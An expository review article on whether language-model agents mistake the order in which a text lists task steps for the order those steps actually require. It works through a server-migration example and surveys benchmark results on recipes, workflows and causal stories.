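# Order of telling and real dependencies in task planning by language-model agents

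## Order of telling, order of doing and dependency

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. A language-model agent is such a model with the means to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language, using tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. Engineers call these tools, and the code that joins them to the model, scaffolding. A chatbot asked to move a website to a new server can only explain how, while an agent can carry out the move and might break the website in the process.

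Definitions of "agent" differ from field to field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used products, 13 of them workflow agents for businesses, without choosing between these definitions. To be included, products had to work with little supervision, break a high-level goal into smaller ones, change things outside the conversation and cope with under-specified instructions. Among other things, this meant being able to make at least three tool calls on their own from a description that did not go step by step. An agent therefore often has to work out what to do first from a loose description of the job.

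A written account of a task is a poor guide to which steps depend on which. Sentences come one at a time, so the writer has to mention one step before another even when neither depends on the other. The question is whether language models can tell when a step really needs the ones before it, or whether they mistake the order of mention for the order the task requires.

The order of telling is the sequence in which a text mentions the steps or events of a task. The execution order is the sequence in which a person or program carries them out. A dependency is a relation between two steps in which one cannot succeed until the other has finished, because it needs the other's result or effect. A dependency graph shows each step as a point and each dependency as an arrow from the step that must come first to the step that needs it. The arrows cannot form a cycle, since no step in the cycle could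 ever start.

Some software works out the order of doing from dependencies, not from the order of telling. HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers and networks from a written description, and the *Terraform Language Documentation* says the order of the blocks in that description is "generally not significant". Terraform uses the references between blocks instead. If the description of a subnet (a section of a network) refers to the network it belongs to, Terraform creates the network first, wherever the two blocks appear in the file. Users can also declare a dependency explicitly. According to HashiCorp's *Dependency Graph*, Terraform turns the references into a graph, checks it for cycles, and starts each item as soon as everything it depends on has finished, running up to ten items at once by default. English has no such convention, so the position of a step in a paragraph may matter a great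 deal or not at all.

### A server migration

Suppose an agent receives this message, with invented but plausible times: "Export the customer database (30 minutes). Draft a notice to customers (20). Build a new server (40). Import the data (25). Switch traffic to the new server (5). Send the notice (5)." Suppose also that nobody changes a customer record in the meantime, so the export stays current.

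The import needs the exported file and a server to put it on. The switch needs the imported data. The notice needs a text and must come after the switch, because it tells customers that the move is complete. These dependencies give five arrows: A→D, C→D, D→E, B→F and E→F.

| Step | Minutes | Needs | Earliest start | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Export the customer database | 30 | nothing | 0 | 30 |
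| B. Draft a notice | 20 | nothing | 0 | 20 |
| C. Build a new server | 40 | nothing | 0 | 40 |
| D. Import the data | 25 | A, C | 40 | 65 |
| E. Switch traffic | 5 | D | 65 | 70 |
| F. Send the notice | 5 | B, E | 70 | 75 |

These arrows define a partial order, which fixes the sequence of some pairs of steps and leaves other pairs free. The notation x ≺ y means "x has to come before y". The relation is a strict partial order if no step has to come before itself, and if x ≺ y and y ≺ z imply x ≺ z. The second condition adds pairs that have no arrow. For instance, the export has to precede the switch because it has to precede the import, and the import has to precede the switch. Six steps make 15 pairs. The five arrows fix five of them, and the second condition fixes five more. The remaining five are free: A with B, A with C, and B with each of C, D and E.

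A valid ordering is a complete sequence of steps that breaks no dependency. Mathematicians call it a linear extension of the partial order, and Minton, Bresina and Drummond, in *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, call it a linearization. In the migration, A and C come in either order, then D, then E. F has to come last, and B can go anywhere before it, which gives B five possible positions. So there are 2 × 5 = 10 valid orderings out of 6! = 720 possible ones. The order of telling, ABCDEF, is one of the ten.

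The less a task's dependency graph constrains the order of its steps, the more valid orderings the task has. Minton and colleagues point out that a plan with no order among its steps has factorially many linearizations, while a totally ordered plan has exactly one. They trace planning with partial orders to Earl Sacerdoti, who proposed it in 1975 to avoid "premature commitments to a particular order" while a program was still searching for a plan. The warning also applies to carrying out a plan somebody has already written.

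The last two columns of the table show what the free pairs are worth in time. The earliest finish of a step is its own duration plus the latest of the earliest finishes among the steps it needs:

finish(x) = duration(x) + max { finish(y) : y ≺ x }

where the maximum is zero if x needs nothing. The import can start at minute 40, when the server is ready, although the exported file has been lying there since minute 30. The whole job takes 75 minutes. The critical path, the chain of dependent steps with the longest total duration, runs C, D, E, F, and 40 + 25 + 5 + 5 = 75. No amount of extra help shortens the job unless it shortens one of those four steps.

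The same task takes 125 minutes if it is read as a chain, in which every step waits for the one before it. Only an agent that can run several steps at once can avoid the extra 50 minutes, by starting the export and the server build in the background and drafting the notice while they run. An agent that does one thing at a time needs 125 minutes under all ten valid orderings. The graph still helps such an agent when something goes wrong. If the export stalls because another process has locked the database, an agent with the graph can work on the server, whereas one that reads the message as a chain waits for the export.

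### Two kinds of error

The chain reading of the message gives 15 pairs of the form "earlier before later". Ten of them are right. The other five are free pairs that become false dependencies, because the model assumes a dependency where none exists.

Making the server build wait for the export adds 30 minutes to the shortest schedule, and making it wait for the draft notice adds 20. Each of the other three false dependencies, taken alone, adds nothing because the notice has plenty of time to spare. An agent could therefore hold several false beliefs about this task and still finish in 75 minutes, so finishing time is a rather insensitive way to detect them.

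The same task can also be told this way: "Switch customer traffic to a new server. Build it, export the customer database from the old machine and import it. Draft a notice to customers and send it." The work and the graph are unchanged, but the order of telling is now E, C, A, D, B, F, with the goal first, which is an ordinary way to brief a colleague. An agent that follows this order switches traffic to a server that has not been built. This reverses three of the ten real orderings, because the build, export and import must all precede the switch. These are missed dependencies, meaning real dependencies that the model overlooks or reverses.

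In this version the mistake would at least be easy to notice, because the command to switch traffic would probably fail without an address to switch to. If the message had begun "Build a new server and switch traffic to it" and mentioned the data afterwards, every command could succeed, but customers would reach a server with an empty database. It would be worse if the job also included wiping the old machine. Wiping doesn't need the export and would work at any time, but if it comes first there is nothing left to export, so the graph needs an arrow between those two steps as well. Minton and colleagues' partial-order planner handles this by ordering two steps whenever one supplies or destroys a condition that the other needs.

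Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, use an example similar to the migration, in which an agent sets up machines in a cloud service. After it has created a private network, it can create a virtual switch and a security group in either order. The security rules need the group, and the machine needs both the switch and the rules. Li and colleagues aim to recover the partial order from many records of successful runs. They consider a missed dependency much worse than a false one, because a false dependency "merely reduces parallelism", while a missed one makes a step start too early and the run crash.

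That ranking seems right for most infrastructure work, but it has exceptions. Under a hard deadline, losing 50 minutes may itself be the failure, and a missed dependency does little harm if the step fails harmlessly and can be run again. If an operator, the person or company that deploys the agent and writes its standing instructions, requires the listed sequence for reasons of policy, law or audit (a binding order), following it is not an error.

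False dependencies are also easier to repair, at least in theory. *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (2011) treats the repair as a formal problem. A program can start from a working plan and efficiently delete orderings until removing any other would break the plan. Finding the smallest possible set of orderings is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large plan. Deleting orderings is also safe for later scheduling, because every schedule that was possible before remains possible.

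However, the program needs a complete formal statement of what each step requires and what it changes, and the migration message doesn't include one. The reader has to know already that an import needs a file and a server, so the agent must use its knowledge of databases to infer the dependencies that Terraform gets from references.

### Why readers infer a sequence

People, too, sometimes put steps in a single sequence when some could be done in any order. For *TaskLAMA*, Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues (2023) collected 1,612 everyday tasks and asked annotators to draw a graph for each, with an arrow wherever one step should be done before another. Their example is a mayonnaise recipe with nine steps, four of which the cook can do in any order. In the first rounds of training, some annotators handed in a linear sequence instead of a graph. After three rounds of practice, this mistake had mostly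 disappeared.

The classic explanation of the habit comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) describes conversation as cooperative and says that listeners interpret a remark by assuming the speaker is trying to be helpful. He spells out this assumption in a set of maxims, such as being truthful and being relevant. The last maxim in the group on manner of speaking is "Be orderly".

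Wilson and Sperber (1998), in *Pragmatics and time*, explain that the maxim requires someone reporting events to tell them in the order they happened. A listener who trusts the speaker to do so can infer the order of events from the order of telling. From "Peter left and Mary got angry", the listener gathers that Peter left first, although the word "and" does not mean "and then".

Wilson and Sperber do not think the maxim explains much, however. Two events mentioned one after the other can be related in time in four ways. The first may precede the second. The two may coincide, as when the home crowd cheers and the away crowd boos. The second may come first, as in "The glass broke. John dropped it." Or the speaker may have no particular order in mind, as in a report of having signed a contract and had tea with a friend on the same day. Wilson and Sperber argue that in all four cases listeners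 use what they know about things like glasses and crowds to find the interpretation that makes the remark worth hearing. A listener who infers that the glass broke because John dropped it can already tell which event came first, so a separate rule about sequence is unnecessary. They also treat sequence and cause as separate questions, because the maxim, even where it holds, does not determine whether one event caused the other.

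If they are right, a competent reader of the migration message relies mainly on knowledge of servers and uses a step's position in the message only where that knowledge is not enough. A reader who relied mainly on position would do just as well on the first version of the message but fail on the second.

All this concerns reports, but an agent mostly receives instructions. Grice remarked that the scheme would have to widen to cover purposes such as "influencing or directing the actions of others". The natural extension is that an orderly writer of instructions lists the steps in an order that works. The first version of the migration message meets that standard, but nine other versions would have met it too. The reader can therefore fairly conclude that no step on the list depends on a later one, but not that each step depends on the one before it.

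Even the narrow conclusion can fail. Grice held that a speaker can cancel such an implication by adding a clause ("in whatever order suits you"), and that context can cancel it by making it plain that the maxim is not in force. In the second version of the message, context cancels the implication for a reader who knows that a server without data is no use to customers.

### How much the order of telling is worth as evidence

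A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much a reader can infer about dependency from the order of telling. Suppose the reader knows nothing about two steps in a task, x and y, except that the text mentions x first. Before looking at the text, the reader gives a probability of 0.3 to y needing x, 0.3 to x needing y, and 0.4 to there being no link. Writers usually mention a step before the steps that need it, so the text mentions x first with probability 0.95 if y needs x, but only 0.05 if x needs y. If there is no link, the probability is 0.5. To update the priors by Bayes' theorem, the reader multiplies each one by the matching probability and divides by the sum of the products, which is 0.285 + 0.015 + 0.2 = 0.5.

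| Relation between the steps | Prior | Chance that x comes first in the text | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y needs x | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.57 |
| x needs y | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| no link | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.40 |

The order of telling nearly settles the direction of any dependency. If there is one, the odds that y needs x, rather than the reverse, have risen from even to 19 to 1. The probability that there is a dependency stays at 0.6, because the two directions had equal priors. If the steps themselves already suggest a direction, so that the priors are 0.5 for "y needs x" and 0.1 for the reverse, seeing x first raises the probability of a dependency from 0.6 to about 0.71, which is only weak evidence for one.

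The prior for "no link" therefore matters a good deal, and 0.4 may be too low. In the pairs of steps on which Yuan and colleagues tested language models, always answering "no dependency" was right 53.8% of the time. If the prior is raised to 0.54 and the rest is split evenly, the posterior for "y needs x" drops to about 0.44. The most likely reading is then that neither step depends on the other, even if the writer always tells steps in order.

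It may still be sensible to do x first. Suppose missing a real dependency is ten times as bad as assuming a false one. Keeping to the listed order is then better whenever the probability that y needs x is above 1/11, or about 9%, and both 0.57 and 0.44 are far above that. A careful agent with no other information would therefore follow the list nearly everywhere, and would behave just like an agent that believed each step depended on the one before. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to ask the agent directly about pairs of steps, or set a task in which the listed order fails or waiting is penalized.

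## Whether models can tell required step order from listed step order

In *CaT-Bench*, Lal, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed language models the goal and numbered steps of a cooking recipe and asked whether one step must happen before another.

The correct answers came from an older collection of 300 English recipes, each with a dependency graph. Two steps count as dependent if a path of arrows leads from one to the other. For a step i and a later step j, Lal and colleagues wrote two questions: "Must Step i happen before Step j?" and "Must Step j happen after Step i?" The questions mean the same thing, so a model should answer "yes" to both if the steps are dependent and "no" to both if they are not.

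Lal and colleagues report that the test has 4,260 questions about 57 recipes. Their main scores use 2,840 of these, half about dependent pairs of steps and half about independent pairs, with equal numbers of "before" and "after" questions in each half. The other 1,420 are probably copies of the independent questions with the two steps swapped in the recipe.

In one of the recipes, for strawberry shortcakes, step 8 is to put the dough on a baking tray, step 9 is to bake it, and step 10 is to move the cakes to a wire rack. The answer to "Must Step 8 happen before Step 10?" is "yes", because the cakes can't be cooled until the dough has been put on the tray and baked. The slides by Lal and colleagues use an almond and chocolate cake as an example of an independent pair. Step 6 is to stir in ground almonds, step 7 is to add half the flour and half the milk, and step 8 is to stir the mixture with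 a wooden spoon. Step 8 depends on both earlier steps, but the flour and milk can be added before the almonds, so the answer to "Must Step 7 happen after Step 6?" is "no".

Some answers in the test are less certain. The paper's example of an independent pair, also from the shortcakes, has "Add sugar; beat until stiff peaks form" as step 7 and beating cream until it thickens as step 12. The official explanation is that the sugar goes into the dough. But stiff peaks form in whipped cream, not dough, so the sugar step almost certainly continues the cream step and has to follow it. "No" is still the correct answer to "Must Step 12 happen after Step 7?" in the original order. Lal and colleagues keep that answer when they swap the two steps, but the sugar step is then step 12, and a cook would say "yes". One doubtful label tells us little about the other questions, though it is a reason not to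 expect a perfect score from any model.

### A lean towards "dependent"

The table shows how nine models scored when they gave only an answer and when Lal and colleagues asked them to explain it afterward. A model's F1 score for an answer rises when it finds more of the pairs that deserve that answer and falls when it gives that answer to other pairs. Each figure is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". Random guessing would score about 0.5, and always answering "yes" would score 0.33.

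| Model | Dependent pairs right | Independent pairs right | F1 | F1, explaining afterwards | Same answer to "before" and "after" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 69% | 0.59 | 0.57 | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81% | 39% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 19% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 22% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 23% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 45% | 66% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 53% |
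| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 37% | 0.55 | 0.73 | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69% | 43% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 46% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 45% |

None of the nine models tested is current. Seven were biased towards answering "dependent", while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were biased the other way. GPT-4o had the strongest bias towards "dependent", answering "yes" to about 87% of the questions when "yes" was correct for half. This bias was strongest for steps far apart in the recipe, where models usually recognized only about 20% of the independent pairs. Late steps often do depend on early ones, so "dependent" is a reasonable guess, but the models made it too often. Lal and colleagues suggest that the models use list order as a shortcut and assume that later steps need earlier ones.

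Asking GPT-4o for an explanation raised its F1 from 0.49 to 0.60 when it reasoned before answering (chain of thought), and to 0.70 when it answered first and explained afterwards. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the answer can't improve it. The improvement came from the change in the prompt, which now also asked the model to explain why or why not. With this prompt, GPT-4o got 57% of the independent pairs right, up from 19% with no explanation. When it reasoned first, it got only about 32% of the independent pairs right, but 98% of the dependent ones.

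Other models improved when they explained their answers afterwards, but they still tended to call steps dependent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only because it found more of the dependent pairs (97%, up from 76%), while its success on independent pairs fell to 44%. Including five worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 0.68, about as much as asking for an explanation did. Taking the majority of several sampled answers made no difference.

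The explanations are not a good way to catch the errors. Human raters gave GPT-4o's explanations for 480 questions an average score of 3.84 out of 5. The average fell to 2.93 when Lal and colleagues counted every explanation of a wrong answer as zero, so raters had evidently found many of those explanations fairly convincing.

Just before publication, Lal and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 0.80 and gave the same answer to both wordings 85% of the time. It still leaned slightly toward dependent pairs, with an F1 of 0.83 on those and 0.76 on independent ones.

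### Copying the list, or just saying yes

A model can say "dependent" too often without copying the listed order. A model that tends to answer "yes" to any question would get the same scores, and so might one that remembers how recipes usually go and treats the usual order as necessary. We can use the almond cake to tell these habits apart if we assume that cookbooks usually put the almonds first, as this recipe does.

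| Question | Correct answer | Always says "yes" | Copies the list | Recalls the usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the almonds go in before the flour? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Must the flour go in before the almonds? | no | yes | no | no |
| Can they go in in either order? | yes | yes | no | no |
| The list now puts the flour first. Must the almonds go in before the flour? | no | yes | no | yes |

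CaT-Bench contains only the kind of question in the top row. Every question follows the order of the list, so all three habits produce a "yes" every time, and the main scores do not distinguish between them.

The comparison of "before" and "after" questions doesn't separate them either, because a model with any of these habits would be perfectly consistent. It does show that the habits don't fully explain the models' answers. A model that answered the two wordings independently, with the same chance of "yes" each time, would agree with itself at least half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with themselves less than half the time, which means the choice between "before" and "after" itself pushed their answers in different directions. GPT-4o agreed with itself 80% of the time, but a model that says "yes" as often as it did would reach about 77% by chance.

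Lal and colleagues meant the swapped recipes as the control. They exchanged the two steps of each independent pair and asked the question with the same step numbers, expecting the same "no". But the question still matches the listed order after the swap, so a model that treats listed order as required order answers "yes" both times and counts as consistent, as does one that always answers "yes". Llama 3 8B had the highest consistency (84%), although it was among the weakest models on the main test.

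GPT-4o's result is more informative. It answered "no" to only 19% of the original questions about independent pairs, yet its answer changed after the swap in 52% of cases. At most 19 of those 52 percentage points can be changes from "no" to "yes", so the answer went from "yes" to "no" in at least about a third of all cases. Neither copying the list order nor always saying "yes" would produce that change. Recalling the usual order would, because after the swap the question asks whether the step that normally comes first must come second. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o reacted to recipes that no longer worked, since swapping two steps that are far apart can move one of them after a step that depends on it.

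A follow-up with pictures, *ISO-Bench* (Sadana, Lal and Zhou, 2025), also counts against copying as the only cause. Models saw a few consecutive written steps and a photograph of another step from the same task, and had to say whether the pictured step must come before or after the written ones. The photograph had no listed position to copy. GPT-4o still leaned towards "dependent", getting 72% of the dependent pairs right and 43% of the independent ones. Llama 3.2, a small model, said "no" almost every time when it answered directly. When it explained first, it leaned the other way, getting 71% of the dependent pairs right and only 13% of the independent ones. This reversal looks like an answering habit, since the steps and photographs were the same both times.

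OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, showed no bias and got 61% right on each kind of pair, but it scored 0.62 where people scored 0.98. Some of that gap comes from vision. Sadana and colleagues attributed 62 of 100 wrong answers by GPT-4o and o3 to errors in causal reasoning, and the rest to misreading the picture or matching it to the wrong step.

### Reversing the pair

Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi (2026), in *MATEO*, came closest to running the controls in the table. They took 300 recipes from an Italian cookery website and paid native speakers to draw a dependency graph for each. The task was difficult enough that about three quarters of an earlier trial group scored below 65%, the minimum annotators had to reach on two trial recipes.

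Roccabruna and colleagues gave the models two steps in English translation, as text, photographs or both. They asked three yes-or-no questions: must step A come before step B, must it come after, and can the two run in parallel? The answers counted only if exactly one was "yes" and the other two were "no". They then reversed the steps, asked again, and gave credit only if the model was right both times.

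A model that answers "yes" to everything scores zero on this test. One that copies the order of presentation also scores zero, because it answers "before" both times. But a model that always answers "independent" would score about 0.61, since 1,573 of the 2,566 test pairs are independent and reversing them doesn't change the correct answer.

When the prompt contained only the two steps and the three questions, every model did badly. GPT-5.1, the strongest, scored 0.07 on text and 0.29 on text with photographs. It did best when the prompt made it work out what each step needs and produces, scoring 0.62 on text and 0.74 with photographs. The 0.62 is about what a model would get by always answering "independent". Roccabruna and colleagues could afford to run GPT-5.1 on only a fifth of the test pairs. The format may also explain part of the improvement, because in the reasoning prompts the model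 chose one of three labels instead of answering three separate questions.

The models' tendency to judge steps dependent mostly disappeared. With photographs, GPT-5.1's F1 on independent pairs rose from 0.39 to 0.87. The models still scored differently on "before" and "after", even though these are the same pairs shown in opposite orders. With reasoning, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.79 on "before" and 0.42 on "after", the much smaller InternVL3.5-8B scored 0.71 and 0.18, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.78 and 0.69.

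The model was choosing between labels, so a habit of saying "yes" cannot explain this difference. Copying the order of presentation can explain it, but so can a preference for the word "before". Nobody ran the test that would rule out that preference, in which the question names the second step first. MATEO is still the best evidence in these studies that order of mention misleads models, although the effect was much smaller in the strongest model. It tests two steps taken out of their recipe, whereas an agent usually gets the whole list.

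InternVL3.5-8B improved considerably after Roccabruna and colleagues trained it on their recipes. It scored 0.69, and its answers about dependent pairs agreed across the two orders 76% of the time, up from 34%.

### Taking the list as the graph

Agents often list their steps before they act, and someone then has to decide which steps depend on which. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, using a language model that is now outdated. The crudest was to treat the model's list as a chain, with each step depending on the one before it. They also asked the model about each pair of steps, with and without written reasoning, and trained a prompt on their human-drawn graphs. Another method was to shuffle the list slightly, have the model score the variants, and assume two steps could be done in either order if both orders appeared among the best variants.

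Each method was scored by matching the model's steps to human-written steps and measuring how many words their immediate predecessors had in common. No method clearly beat the chain, which treats the listed order as the required order and scored 18.3 out of 100. Asking about pairs scored 13.6, or 14.0 with reasoning, while the trained prompt reached 18.0 and scoring the variants reached 18.4.

This result is only limited support for listed order, because the measure is insensitive. Most of the words failed to match under every method, so a better graph might barely change the score. The human graphs are also nearly as sparse as chains, averaging 6.9 arrows for 7.5 steps, compared with 6.5 arrows for a chain.

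When Yuan and colleagues removed the matching problem by asking about the steps people had written, the methods differed in accuracy. Asking the model about pairs of steps gave the right answer 47.5% of the time, or 49.6% with reasoning, which is worse than always answering "no dependency" (53.8%). The trained prompt was right 78.6% of the time. The model could evidently learn to make these judgements from about a thousand annotated tasks, but it did not make them reliably when asked a plain question.

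### Putting shuffled steps back in order

Many tests of procedural understanding shuffle the steps of a procedure and require the model to restore the original sequence, not to identify which steps depend on others. *StepBench* (2026) includes a test of this sort and distinguishes benchmarks that judge pairs of steps from those that require a full ordering.

In Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, the example is an apple and cheese casserole. The original recipe creams butter, sugar and cheese, adds flour, puts apples in a dish, spreads the mixture over them and bakes. The apples can go into the dish at any point before the spreading, so there are three valid orderings, and only one counts as correct. A model that starts with the apples has a perfectly good plan, but it puts only three of the six lines in their reference positions and gets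 50% for accuracy. (The sixth line is "serves 4-6", which isn't a step at all.)

Anika and Miah knew that some steps are interchangeable, and they used a language model to filter out recipes whose order was flexible. It kept 1,740 of 5,000. But the filtering required the model to determine whether each step depends on the one before, and its ability to do that is in doubt. If it mistook listed order for dependency, it would have kept flexible recipes and wrongly classed them as strict.

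The best model, GPT-4o mini, put 64% of the steps in their exact positions. Its average rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's tau) was 0.90, which means that about 95% of all pairs of steps were in the original order. A model can score this well by remembering the usual order of recipe steps, and it could restore every recipe perfectly while treating each step as dependent on the one before. A sequence has to put every pair of steps in some order, so it contains no information about which pairs could have gone in either order.

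*MCPGen* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test on material much closer to an agent's work. The researchers rebuilt 100 automation workflows from public templates, for jobs such as processing restaurant orders or answering customers on WhatsApp. They then shuffled the steps, replaced the step numbers with random codes, removed the links from each step to the next, and asked 11 models to restore the links. Gemini 3 Flash did best with an overall score of 88.5%, GPT-5.2 scored 83.7%, and GPT-4o mini came last with 70.7%.

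These scores are far higher than those on the recipe tests, but the models had more help. The shuffled steps still contained references to one another's outputs, much like those Terraform uses to build its graph. The prompt also included the rule that a step must wait for any output it refers to, and a typical sequence of step types, from validation to output. Yang and colleagues allowed for alternative orders in branching workflows by checking the reference links instead of comparing whole sequences.

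Extra dependencies, however, lower a model's score only slightly. The dependency score is the share of the reference links that the model recovers, so a model could link every step to every other and get full marks on it, although another part of the overall score penalizes wrong connections. The reference links also record how a workflow ran, which is not always how it had to run. For example, one price-tracking workflow collects and parses competitors' pages, then looks up the company's own prices, then compares the two sets of prices. Looking up the company's own prices requires nothing from the competitors' pages, but Yang and colleagues describe the workflow as a long sequential chain, and a model that ran the two lookups side by side would lose marks.

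Step order was also not the main obstacle when models had to complete a half-finished workflow and write the program to execute it. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 57% of cases. Yang and colleagues sorted 743 failures by their error messages. More than half came from badly formed tool calls or code that would not load, and only 100 fell under logic and control flow, the category that would include a wrong order.

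## Reading causes off the order of events in a story

Recipes nearly always list their steps in an order that works, so a model that infers dependencies from that order may invent some but will seldom get one backwards. Stories can be a harder test, because a storyteller can start with the effect and explain it afterwards. The reader then needs phrases such as "because" and "as a result of" to tell which event caused which.

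*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used such stories to test whether language models follow the position heuristic, treating whatever the text mentions first as the cause. The post hoc fallacy instead treats whatever happened first as the cause. In these stories the cause always happens first, even when the text mentions it last, so the two can give different answers. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to more models and more complicated stories.

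### A story with a known answer

Yamin and colleagues first set the correct answer, a chain of causes, and then generate a story from it. A language model invents a set of events, such as an art exhibition, a wine tasting and a charity fundraiser. The researchers pick some at random and link them so that each event causes the next. A model then writes one sentence for each link, and the sentence has to make clear that the second event would not have happened without the first. Stories told forwards present the links in order and mention the cause before the effect in each sentence. Stories told backwards reverse both orders.

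The model under test is given only the story and must either answer questions of the form "Did A cause B?", where indirect causes count, or write out the whole causal chain. Yamin and colleagues generated about 2,500 stories with 4 to 20 events each. As a check, they gave graduate students 150 of the stories and the names of the events. Two students read each story, and both recovered the exact chain 98% of the time.

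One of the study's four-event chains runs from bankruptcy to bad credit to rejection to anger. Told forwards, it could read, "Her bankruptcy left her with bad credit. The bad credit led the bank to reject her. The rejection made her angry." Told backwards, it could read, "She was angry because the bank had rejected her. The rejection was due to her bad credit. The bad credit came from her bankruptcy."

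| Question | Order suggests, told forwards | Order suggests, told backwards | Text supports, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the bankruptcy cause the bad credit? | yes | no | yes |
| Did the bankruptcy cause the anger? | yes | no | yes |
| Did the rejection cause the bad credit? | no | yes | no |
| Did the anger cause the bankruptcy? | no | yes | no |

Four events make 12 questions of this kind. A reader who relied only on the order of mention would get all 12 right on the forward story and all 12 wrong on the backward one. But a reader could also get all 12 right on both stories without reading either, because most people know that bankruptcy damages a credit rating. So for their main test of order, Yamin and colleagues used events with no familiar connection, like the exhibition and the fundraiser.

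### Telling it backwards

GPT-4o did very well on the forward stories and much worse on the backward ones, where its accuracy tended to fall further as the chains grew longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1 also did much worse on backward stories. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and putting worked examples in the prompt didn't help much either, although one of the examples was a story told backwards. Yamin and colleagues show the accuracy for each chain length in charts but don't print the figures. They describe GPT-4's accuracy on backward stories in the 2024 experiments as close to random at every length.

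GPT-4's accuracy was close to random, which is poor but well above the zero that relying only on position would produce. The order of telling evidently led to some wrong answers but didn't determine all of them. Accuracy alone can't show whether GPT-4 followed the order about half the time or often lost track of the story and guessed.

GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 reasoning model run at a high reasoning setting, closed the gap. It also made a few mistakes on forward stories, where several older models were nearly perfect. Yamin and colleagues take those mistakes as a sign that it was reasoning instead of using a shortcut. The closed gap is better evidence of reasoning, since mistakes on the easier forward stories could have many causes.

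### Remembered knowledge as a second shortcut

A model can also ignore the story and answer from what it learned about the world in training. To test for this separately, Yamin and colleagues told every story in the order its events happened, so that the order of mention always gave the right answer, and chose events whose causal links contradict common sense.

In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which leads to increased happiness, which improves cognitive function. The text and the order of telling both support the conclusion that the stressful job caused the happiness, but common sense suggests it didn't. A model that says it didn't can't be copying the order.

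GPT-4o did badly on these stories but well on matching ones that agreed with common sense. In the 2024 experiments, the models sometimes described the link in the story in their written reasoning and then rejected it as illogical, despite instructions in the prompt to ignore outside information.

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2026), a study of whether models notice incoherent stories, provides similar evidence. Models were more sensitive to an event that clashed with its setting, such as a rainy day in the desert, than to a character who acted against an established trait, such as a vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger. A reader can notice the odd rain from general knowledge, but has to remember what the story said about Mary to notice the odd order. The reasoning models in the study still had this problem.

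### Stories from real causal claims

Stories about invented events are artificial, so Yamin and colleagues repeated the tests with causal chains from CauseNet, a large database of causal claims collected from Wikipedia and other web pages. GPT-4o wrote the sentences for the semi-synthetic version. The real-world version used sentences from the web pages, and a model checked that each one followed from the last.

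The 2024 experiments tested the two shortcuts in combination. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether one event typically causes another, and counted a conflict when its answer disagreed with the story. About 39% of pairs conflicted. One example is a chain leading from streambank erosion to higher prices. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of answers that the researchers read off a graph GPT-4o had extracted from the story.

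| Sentences | General knowledge | Forwards | Backwards | Forwards, from graph | Backwards, from graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | agrees | 97.9% | 95.9% | 98.5% | 88.0% |
| Written by GPT-4o | conflicts | 65.5% | 45.6% | 97.7% | 84.3% |
| From web pages | agrees | 95.5% | 92.4% | 87.7% | 57.9% |
| From web pages | conflicts | 48.0% | 27.4% | 85.7% | 53.1% |

Telling a story backwards lowered GPT-4o's score by only two or three percentage points when the story agreed with general knowledge, but by about 20 when it conflicted. A test using only stories that agree with general knowledge would therefore have found almost no effect of order. Step-by-step reasoning helped with the conflicting stories, but GPT-4o still scored 10 to 13 points lower on backward versions than on forward ones.

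These figures may understate the effect of order, because the CauseNet stories were not fully reversed. The prompt put the sentences in reverse order but didn't require the effect to come first within each sentence. In the backward bankruptcy story that GPT-4o wrote, bad credit "had led to the rejection", so that sentence still names the cause first. Some of the stories made from web-page sentences are also barely coherent. The backward bankruptcy story of this kind goes from the anger of a "serial bully" to what reads like an advertisement for loans. Students could still recover the chains from these stories about 97% of the time, but some of GPT-4o's lower scores probably come from the poor text.

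In 2026, Yamin and colleagues used a stricter definition of conflict that also required the model to call the link atypical, which only about 5% of CauseNet relations met. On forward stories, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.8% without a conflict to 67.2% with one when GPT-4o had written the sentences, and from 90.9% to 52.1% when the sentences came from the web. The smaller Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 61.4% and from 81.6% to 48.8%, respectively.

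### Forks and colliders

In a chain, every event is linked to every other, directly or indirectly, so a model can get the direction of a link wrong but can't invent a link between unrelated events. The chain stories therefore test for something like reversed dependencies, but not for false ones, which were the main concern in the recipe tests.

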